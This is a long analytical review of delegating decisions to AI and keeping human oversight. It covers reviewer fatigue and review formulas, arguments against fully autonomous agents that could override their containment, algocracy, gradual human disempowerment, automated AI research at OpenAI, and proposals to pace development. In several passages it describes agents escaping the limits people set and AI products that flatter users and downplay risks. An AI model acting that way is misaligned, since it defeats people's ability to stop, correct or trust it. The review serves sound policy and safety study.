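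This is a simulation, and its result depends heavily on Turan's assumption about how quickly reviewers tire. Real reviewers also start out worse than the simulated ones. The 1,053 testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. It is also not always clear which actions are dangerous. Three AI personas standing in for human reviewers agreed only moderately about the same 125 actions (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The best share of actions to send to reviewers could therefore be quite different in a real office, and may well be lower, because two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous and most everyday requests are not.

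Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates how much review a system needs. Let s be the share of outputs the agent gets right by itself, c the share of errors the reviewer catches in the outputs they see, and p the share that must be right in the end. The reviewer then has to see at least

(p − s) / ((1 − s) × c)

of the outputs. If the agent is right 55 percent of the time, the reviewer catches 65 percent of errors and the target is 80 percent, the reviewer must see 85 percent of the outputs. With an agent that is right 75 percent of the time, 31 percent would be enough.

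The formula assumes that the reviewer catches the same share of errors however much they review. If reviewing that much tires them until they catch only half, the first system reaches about 74 percent, and even reviewing everything would only raise it to 77.5 percent. Its owner would have to improve the agent, hire more reviewers or accept lower quality. The formula also assumes that outputs are chosen for review at random. The agent makes 450 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer has to see about 385 of them to correct 250. That means reviewing 855 outputs chosen at random, but only about 428 if nine in ten of those sent for review are wrong.

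Azevedo also points out that good review can hide a weak agent. If the agent is right two thirds of the time and the reviewer corrects 70 percent of its errors, 90 percent of the final results are right. A manager who sees only these results might conclude that the agent no longer needs a reviewer. The organisation should therefore keep the agent's uncorrected work and use it to decide whether to give the agent more autonomy. Azevedo supports the theory with simulations, so organisations would have to measure their own values of s and c.

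Limiting the requests sent to an overseer protects the overseer's attention and, if the filter that selects them is good, the people whom errors would harm. But nobody looks at the dangerous actions the filter misses. The delegator should decide openly how many of these to accept, and take responsibility for them.

### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues, who argued in 2026 that oversight degrades the overseer, list measures that could slow or reverse the decline. Some deliberately make approval harder. Reviewers may have to record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before an important approval. Mitchell and colleagues and Ghanem all cite work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that designs which make people think first reduce over-reliance on AI. But users may like such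 designs less. A question that takes 20 seconds to answer would also add more than an hour to a day with 200 requests, so it makes sense to ask it only for the few requests that matter most.

Friction that makes overseers reflect is easiest to justify when they are deciding about someone else. For example, a decision about a claimant's money justifies taking 20 seconds of an examiner's time. When people use an agent for their own affairs, forcing them to reflect restricts them for their own good. Mitchell and colleagues also list a gentler option, letting users choose whether and when to see the AI's answer.

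Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks deal with tiredness, and they work even when reviewers don't notice that their attention has slipped. But rotation has a drawback missing from the list. If every new reviewer needs the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's plant operators took to get their bearings, replacing reviewers every half hour would leave hardly any time for supervision. Rotation therefore suits separate short cases, such as invoices, better than one long task.

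Mitchell and colleagues also want people to do the underlying work regularly without AI. This protects the overseer's skill and the delegator's ability to take the work back. If 20 claims examiners each spend half a day a fortnight on unaided work, the agency spends the equivalent of one full-time examiner's hours on it. Unaided work may also harm decision subjects, since a patient whose doctor is practising without AI might get a worse examination. Practising on old cases with known answers would avoid that problem and show whether the doctor's skill is fading. It is still unclear how much practice people need, particularly because the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies reached different results.

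Employers can check whether all this works by planting known errors and counting how many their reviewers catch. A reviewer who misses several could get a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the results to judge performance instead. The researchers also propose that no one who gains from an approval should oversee it. A bank can keep sales staff away from loan approvals, but someone who uses a personal agent is both the overseer and the person who wants the job done.

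The list is based on existing research on each measure. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures but did not test any combination, so it is unclear which combination's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

### Software that represents the user's preferences

All of these measures help people supervise a system that somebody else designed. Paola Inverardi, a computer scientist at the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy, proposes giving people their own software to deal with such systems for them. *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems* starts with the example of a program that serves customers strictly in order of arrival. The program may seem fair, but it prevents customers from giving up their place to an older person, a choice that the law leaves to them.

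Inverardi borrows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between "hard" and "soft" ethics. Hard ethics consists of the values that shape the law, which every system must respect. Soft ethics covers what people ought to do beyond that, including their personal moral preferences. The manufacturer would remain responsible for hard ethics, while the user's own software would express their soft ethics. Exosoul, a project at the University of L'Aquila, aims to generate this software automatically as a personalised "exoskeleton" for each user.

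Suppose two driverless cars are heading for the same parking space. The nearer car would normally take it, but the passenger in the other car is in poor health and has allowed the software to share this with nearby cars. The profile of the nearer car's passenger includes a disposition to be generous to people in poor health, so the nearer car leaves the space for the other.

The software first has to learn what its user would want. In *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions*, Donati, Assadi and colleagues (2024) plan to present people with everyday dilemmas, ask what they would do and why, and record the answers as tendencies that particular circumstances trigger. In *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity*, De Sanctis, Inverardi and Pelliccione (2024) say users should be able to keep adjusting a system while it runs. They note that this requires a language simple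 enough for non-programmers but precise enough to avoid misunderstandings.

Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, tested a related idea in simulation. A robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks for help finding a pharmacy. Each has rated from 1 to 5 how much priority various groups should get. Bob gives 5 to people with small children and 4 to elderly people. Alice's request scores higher than Bob's by his own ratings once the robot considers her child, so it keeps helping her. If the two people's ratings conflict, the robot falls back on a default such as first come, first served. The robot responded within 1.5 seconds.

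The method adds the ranks, which may misrepresent what people believe. Two conditions ranked 3 outweigh one ranked 5, but someone might think a serious illness should come before any number of lesser reasons. The simulation also did not test whether real people would accept the result as their own choice.

This is a problem for the whole proposal. A passenger whose car gives up a parking space has not decided to be generous to this stranger, and might have had a good reason to refuse that day. The exoskeleton is another autonomous system, and its user has to supervise it too. It could preserve meta-autonomy if it let the user refuse at the time and explained its actions afterwards. But if it asked about every parking space, approval fatigue would return.

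The proposal stands out because it gives the people affected by a decision software that could represent their wishes, even when they didn't choose the system making the decision, as in a queue or a shared building. But it works only if the other system's operator allows negotiation. A bank has little reason to let an applicant's software influence a lending decision unless the law requires it. People also give up privacy, since the passenger in poor health gets the space only by disclosing the illness.

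### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the highest level of autonomy should be off limits. They rank agents by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, it chooses between paths, selects tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code beyond limits that people have set.

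1. The more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risks to safety, security and privacy, because small errors can combine and the agent can affect more systems.
2. Some benefits also grow with autonomy, including efficiency and help for people with disabilities.
3. An agent that can write and run any code might override the limits meant to contain it, so people could lose the ability to stop the harm.
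4. Agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks, so nobody should build fully autonomous ones.

The evidence for the first two steps comes from a review of how autonomy affects 14 values, based on products, surveys, news reports and research. It shows the direction of each effect but not its size, so it cannot establish by itself that the risks outweigh the benefits. The paper also describes a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way and people found the error by comparing different warning systems. This incident is a strong reason to keep people in charge of launching nuclear weapons, but it is less relevant to actions that are easy to undo.

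Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control over any artificial general intelligence, and they find no clear benefit in giving up that control completely. They are responding to the view that a fully autonomous system of this kind could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change.

Feng and colleagues suggest two situations in which level 5 may be beneficial. First, a person's involvement may make the result worse, particularly when the information is too complex for them to understand. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected support this for tasks where the AI is more accurate than the person. Second, an agent may work in a closed environment where its mistakes cannot affect anyone outside. But Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases.

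According to Ghanem, AI systems in a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, and fixed 68 percent of those, under a strict ban on human help. They also discovered 18 unknown flaws in real programs, at an average cost of about $152 per task. These results show clear benefits of working without people. But because the organisers had set the task and the boundaries, the contest supports letting agents work alone within limits rather than letting them change those limits.

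What the proposed ban would forbid depends on which part of the definition counts. If it covers any agent that writes and runs new code, it would rule out the coding agents that many developers now use every day. If it covers only agents that can go beyond the limits people set, it would allow a coding agent confined to a test environment, and perhaps Feng and colleagues' level 5 agents, whose users keep an off-switch. The narrower reading fits the paper's reasoning better, because its main argument is about people losing the power to stop the system.

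On that reading, Mitchell and colleagues largely agree with their critics. Ghanem would let machines do some jobs unsupervised, but still wants a person to decide what the system is for, answer for the results and be able to halt it. An off-switch is enough for a job that can safely stop halfway, such as searching a copy of a program for flaws, but it helps much less when an agent has already sent a payment.

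## Delegation by whole institutions and societies

Nobody can switch off all the software that a country's banks, employers and public agencies depend on in the way that an owner can switch off a single agent. Even if each organisation had good reasons to delegate, the public could end up with little say, because nobody decided how much the organisations should hand over in total. How serious this is depends on whether people can still understand and influence the institutions that make decisions about them, and whether those institutions will still need people enough to listen to them.

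### Danaher's argument about algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that governments could make better decisions by using software but lose legitimacy as a result. An algocracy is a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. A tax office is partly algocratic if software chooses whom to audit, even if an official signs every letter.

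A public procedure needs legitimacy to have rightful authority over the people it coerces. Danaher holds that legitimacy depends on procedures as well as outcomes. If only outcomes counted, a court could justify cruelty to witnesses whenever it produced more accurate evidence, and if only procedures counted, the court could justify a process that treated everyone with respect but clearly led to bad decisions.

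The argument is modelled on one by the philosopher David Estlund about "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable. He points out that people who care mainly about outcomes may have to accept the following reasoning.

1. There are standards for good outcomes that do not depend on the procedure, and we should judge public decisions by them.
2. In any society, some people know better than others how to meet those standards.
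3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the authority.
4. Societies should therefore concentrate authority in a knowledgeable elite.

Estlund rejects the conclusion because authority also has to rest on reasons that the people under it can understand. An elite may be unable to explain its reasons to everyone else, and sometimes its members cannot fully state them even to themselves. Danaher argues that software can take the place of the elite, since governments favour it because it, too, seems to know better.

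1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits both participation and comprehension.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. A program puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products end up side by side. The workers know the system is meant to save space and time, but they cannot find anything without the program's directions. Danaher expects public decisions to go the same way, moving gradually from systems that are easy to understand to ones that nobody can understand.

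Danaher argues that a state that coerces people it regards as moral equals owes them the chance to examine the factors it used, and not just a rough idea of what a system does, such as picking out likely tax evaders. Governments could in principle insist on software that allows this. But companies and agencies have reasons to keep their methods secret, programs that learn from data often cannot produce an explanation of their results, and each new program interacts with many older ones.

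### Why Danaher rejects the obvious remedies

Danaher thinks that removing the software from public decisions, the simplest remedy, would sacrifice too much. Tax offices are short of staff, and software can find patterns of evasion that officials miss, recovering money that pays for public services. Software may also improve procedures. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and suggests that the majority may prefer human officials because that bias favours them. Danaher doesn't fully endorse this, since programmers can build their own biases into software, but thinks that careful designers could reduce them.

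The alternative is to keep the software and find some other way to preserve people's part in decisions. Danaher considers four.

- People could review the software's decisions. But some systems are too complex to review, and where experts can do it, courts and citizens would have to take the experts' word. That replaces algocracy with epistocracy.
- Drugs or implants could improve people's thinking. They might narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but a somewhat cleverer person still couldn't follow a program that sifts billions of records.
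- Citizens could use cameras and other devices to watch officials in return. A recording may show what an official did, but it won't explain why the software flagged somebody.
- Each citizen could have a program of their own to interpret the government's. Most people would depend on somebody else to build it, and companies and governments would still hold far more data. Danaher adds that the best human-computer chess teams of the time were those in which the person deferred to the computer, so citizens with such programs might simply follow a second machine.

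Danaher concludes that the best hope is to combine the first two, with a law that restricts governments to reviewable software and enhancement that lets ordinary people review it. The law is achievable, but the enhancement may not arrive in time, if at all.

### Whether officials are easier to understand

Existing bureaucracies are opaque too. Few people could say how a tax inspector chooses whom to audit, and everyone relies on experts to explain complicated rules. Danaher accepts this but sees it as a compromise we should overcome if we can. He thinks software may make it worse by widening the gap between those who control the data and everyone else.

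This answer does not show that software is harder to understand than the officials it replaces. An official can give reasons, but they may not be the real ones, and nobody can rerun the decision to find out. A court could, however, run a program on 1,000 invented claims that differ only in one fact, such as the claimant's postcode, and see whether the results change. Such a test can show which facts matter even when nobody can follow the calculation.

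The welfare scandals in Michigan and Australia also fit Danaher's second premise less well than one might expect. Both systems averaged people's income over time, a method simple enough to explain in a sentence. People could not understand their debts because the agencies explained the method badly and put the burden of proof on them. A government can fix that kind of opacity by publishing its rules. With programs that learn from data, such as one that ranks taxpayers by thousands of weak signals, the main obstacle to understanding is complexity.

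Another reply is that citizens participate by voting for the people who make the rules, and they can still do this when software applies those rules. They have hardly ever taken part in individual audits. Ben Green's proposal to require public approval before an agency adopts an algorithm would give them more say than they had over the clerks. Danaher could answer that approval means little if voters cannot tell what a learning system will do, but voters can ask for evidence of how the system treated people in trials.

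Danaher's argument is therefore strongest where a government coerces people on the basis of a learned model that outsiders cannot test, and weak where the rules are public and simple. Researchers could measure any loss of understanding by asking several hundred people, before and after an agency adopts software, what the decision about them was based on and what would have changed it. If as many people answer correctly afterwards, understanding has not declined.

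### Gradual disempowerment

Danaher worries that people will not understand their institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises the further possibility that institutions will stop needing people. It contrasts this with the sudden takeover by a hostile AI described in much of the literature on AI risk. In its scenario, institutions reach this point through many separate decisions to replace people, without any AI having to plan it.

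1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something bad for people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
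5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. People could end up permanently unable to command resources or affect what happens to them.

Competition drives the third step. Suppose human review adds 4 percent to the costs of a haulage company with a profit margin of 3 percent. If its rivals drop review and lose no customers, the company must do the same or run at a loss, even if its managers, drivers and customers would all prefer to keep the reviewers. Sharma and colleagues, who studied disempowerment in individual conversations with Claude, expect people to lose work first to teams of people and AI. If those teams are more efficient but act on values their human members do not hold, much of the economy could drift from what people want even though people still appear to be doing the work.

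People who no longer earn wages lose the bargaining power that comes from being able to withhold their work. They also lose influence as consumers, unless they have another income.

AI systems may come to produce most of what people read, watch and discuss. Until now, ideas that made their followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out with those followers. That limit disappears if a society no longer depends on human work, so a harmful ideology could spread much further.

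Governments have had to keep their citizens reasonably healthy, educated and content because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that could do without citizens in these roles to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and so depends less on its people's consent. They warn that officials might come to see human decision-making as "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized". If they did, the reasons for delegating one decision would also justify delegating nearly all the others.

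The three processes can reinforce one another. A company that grows rich from AI can pay for lobbying and for media that praise automation. Voters who accept the message may elect a government that removes the remaining rules on human review, which lets the company replace more people.

### Objections to the scenario

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts the economic step of the disempowerment argument. He argues that if AI does all the work, people will earn no wages but will still receive the income from the companies they own. Even if AI systems were paid, governments could tax their income and give the money to people. Consumers with money would also keep influence over culture, because producers would have to make what they want. Davidson expects the danger to be that a few people own nearly everything. He guesses that well-aligned AI completely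 disempowering humanity is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Ownership may protect people less than it seems to. It depends on a state that enforces property rights, and someone who loses their savings when nobody needs their labour can't earn them back. People can also own something in name only. Britain still collects taxes for "His Majesty", who has almost no say over how the government spends them. The comparison is limited, because English kings lost that power largely through civil war and revolution, and people losing control to machines might fight just as openly. Consumers choose culture according to their tastes, but whoever produces the culture helps to shape those tastes.

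The disagreement matters less for human autonomy than it may seem. If 1% of people own nearly all the companies and the rest live on payments that the owners could stop, almost everyone has lost control, even though humanity as a whole has kept it. Davidson finds this outcome quite plausible and agrees that markets and competition could produce it without anyone trying to seize power.

Davidson's other main objection is that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people. Human leaders are often selfish or incompetent, and honest, capable AI might get people more of what they want. Everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. This is a serious argument about outcomes, but it conflicts with Danaher's first premise, because someone might get good schools and low taxes from a government that never asks for their opinion and still object to having no say. Whether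 delegation is good for people also depends on whom the AI serves. A government's AI might faithfully serve the institution, or the president, without serving the citizens.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment treat technology as the main cause of events and leave out opposition, so that each loss of influence leads to the next. In reality people strike, protest, vote and change their minds. They may do so well before the technology arrives, much as a bank can fail because its customers believe it is about to. This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as a forecast. But opposition also has to be effective. A strike puts less pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers with software, so workers who want to use that kind of leverage have to do it while employers still need them.

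*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that laws may not protect people who have lost their leverage over AI. Institutions protect a weak party by ensuring that a strong one would lose from conflict, and the protection lasts only if that loss stays large compared with what the AI can produce. If a law binds even without such leverage, somebody has to enforce it, and people then depend on the enforcer's values. The paper also argues that economic growth may not make it cheap to look after everyone, because a far richer AI can outbid people for land, energy and materials. A pensioner whose income doubles can afford less electricity if the price has risen fourfold.

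Davidson expects societies to notice these problems as they develop and to respond with the help of AI, but also sketches the strongest case for a future in which they don't and everyone loses power. Davidson found this case more convincing than expected, though still much less plausible than one in which some people keep power. In the sketch, about 20 leading AI companies compete to sell products that flatter their users and play down long-term risks. Cautious people use AI less and lose ground, while others adopt beliefs that justify what they already do. None of this is certain, but researchers can check whether organisations that worry about delegation slow down or carry on anyway.

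### AI research that runs without people

AI companies are a good test case because they compete intensely and the work they delegate helps determine how capable the next AI systems will be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
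| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. The company warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). If researchers have learned to delegate the tasks agents do well, the success rate would have risen even without better agents.

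So far, people have mostly kept the decisions about aims. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI still set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or release a system, and that agents rarely did high-level planning. Researchers on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

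Supervision is already under strain. Infobae reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day. If a working day is eight hours, a researcher who did nothing but supervise could spend at most about ten minutes on each hour of agent work. Some of this work, such as watching a training run, needs little checking. But researchers also said that agents produced low-quality work that people had to review closely before using it on a larger scale.

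The delegation would also be hard to reverse. In two separate questions, OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power or staff they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of computing power and 40 percent of staff. The trades were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a team would expect to fall well behind if it stopped using agents while its rivals continued.

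OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although it says it does not know how to safely achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that on the September weekend when the company published its first figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to set mandatory safety rules. OpenAI keeps accelerating even though its chief scientist wants the industry to slow down, which is largely what we would expect if the competitive argument is right. This does not prove the argument, because the company may also believe that the benefits justify the speed.

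### Proposals to slow the pace

People inside the industry have asked governments to change these incentives. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that pacing is needed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

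On 30 November Amodei also proposed legislation that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop a more advanced one, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait, and Amodei compares the wait to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its most advanced models, except for safety work, and has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

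A wait of this kind slows a fast process much more than a slow one. Suppose the current model could build its successor's successor in 120 days, and the new model could do it in 60. During a 90-day wait, the current model does three quarters of the work, and the new one then finishes the rest in 15 days, so the total rises from 60 days to 105. If the new model could do the job in 10 days, the total rises from 10 days to about 93. The rule therefore slows companies relatively little while progress depends on people, and much more once people are no longer the bottleneck.

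Even the smaller delay could matter in a race. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In the first example, each generation takes 45 days longer, so four generations would use up a six-month lead if the Chinese companies kept their pace. But those companies might slow down too, because they learn from American models. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

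Critics attack the proposal from both sides. Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, and considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to serve their own interests.

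Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI start-up Argil, makes a similar objection in more detail. Le Pogam argues that companies that can afford many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers, and that Amodei says nothing about how to keep officials honest if they have the power to stop a model. The point about newcomers is weaker against the waiting period than against the rest of the plan. The wait would bind whoever has the most advanced model, often Anthropic, and would not affect a start-up that builds products on existing models. The plan's mandatory assessments and permanent evaluators, however, cost money and could deter a new competitor. The point about officials applies to any rule that someone has to enforce, including a ban.

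A 60-day wait would help keep people in charge if researchers could find a model's dangerous faults in that time and had the authority to act on them. If the model is too complex for them to study without AI, they have delegated part of the check as well. The law could address this by making the end of the wait depend on results, such as independent testers finding most of the faults that the company planted in a copy of the model.

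### What large companies disclose

Societies can respond to problems as they emerge only if organisations notice them and tell others. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the top 100 by market value and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. An AI model classified the relevant passages by type of risk, and people checked the results.

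One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency, which includes delegating key decisions to AI in ways that reduce people's control and autonomy. Four of the top 100 companies acknowledged it and none of the other 100 did, so an estimated 0.4 percent of the top 1,000 did (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.1 percent). All four were in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and media. Of the top 100, 41 percent acknowledged discrimination by AI, but none acknowledged the risk that competition leads companies to deploy unsafe AI or that AI concentrates power in a few hands, although experts had rated both among the most severe.

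These companies may be managing the risk without publishing anything about it. A company that describes its human oversight without mentioning what could go wrong would probably not count as reporting the risk. The sample also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange when the researchers drew it up in December 2025. But Saeri and colleagues point to earlier research showing that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect those that fall on others. Loss of agency fits this pattern well. When a bank automates its lending, the loss falls on applicants, who can no longer try to persuade a person, rather than on the bank's shareholders.

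Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a short list of common risks, plus others that depend on their industry and on whether they build or use AI. Companies would tell readers more about delegation by publishing figures than by stating that the risk exists. A bank could publish how many lending decisions its software makes alone, how often its staff overturn them, and how long it could keep lending if it had to switch the software off.
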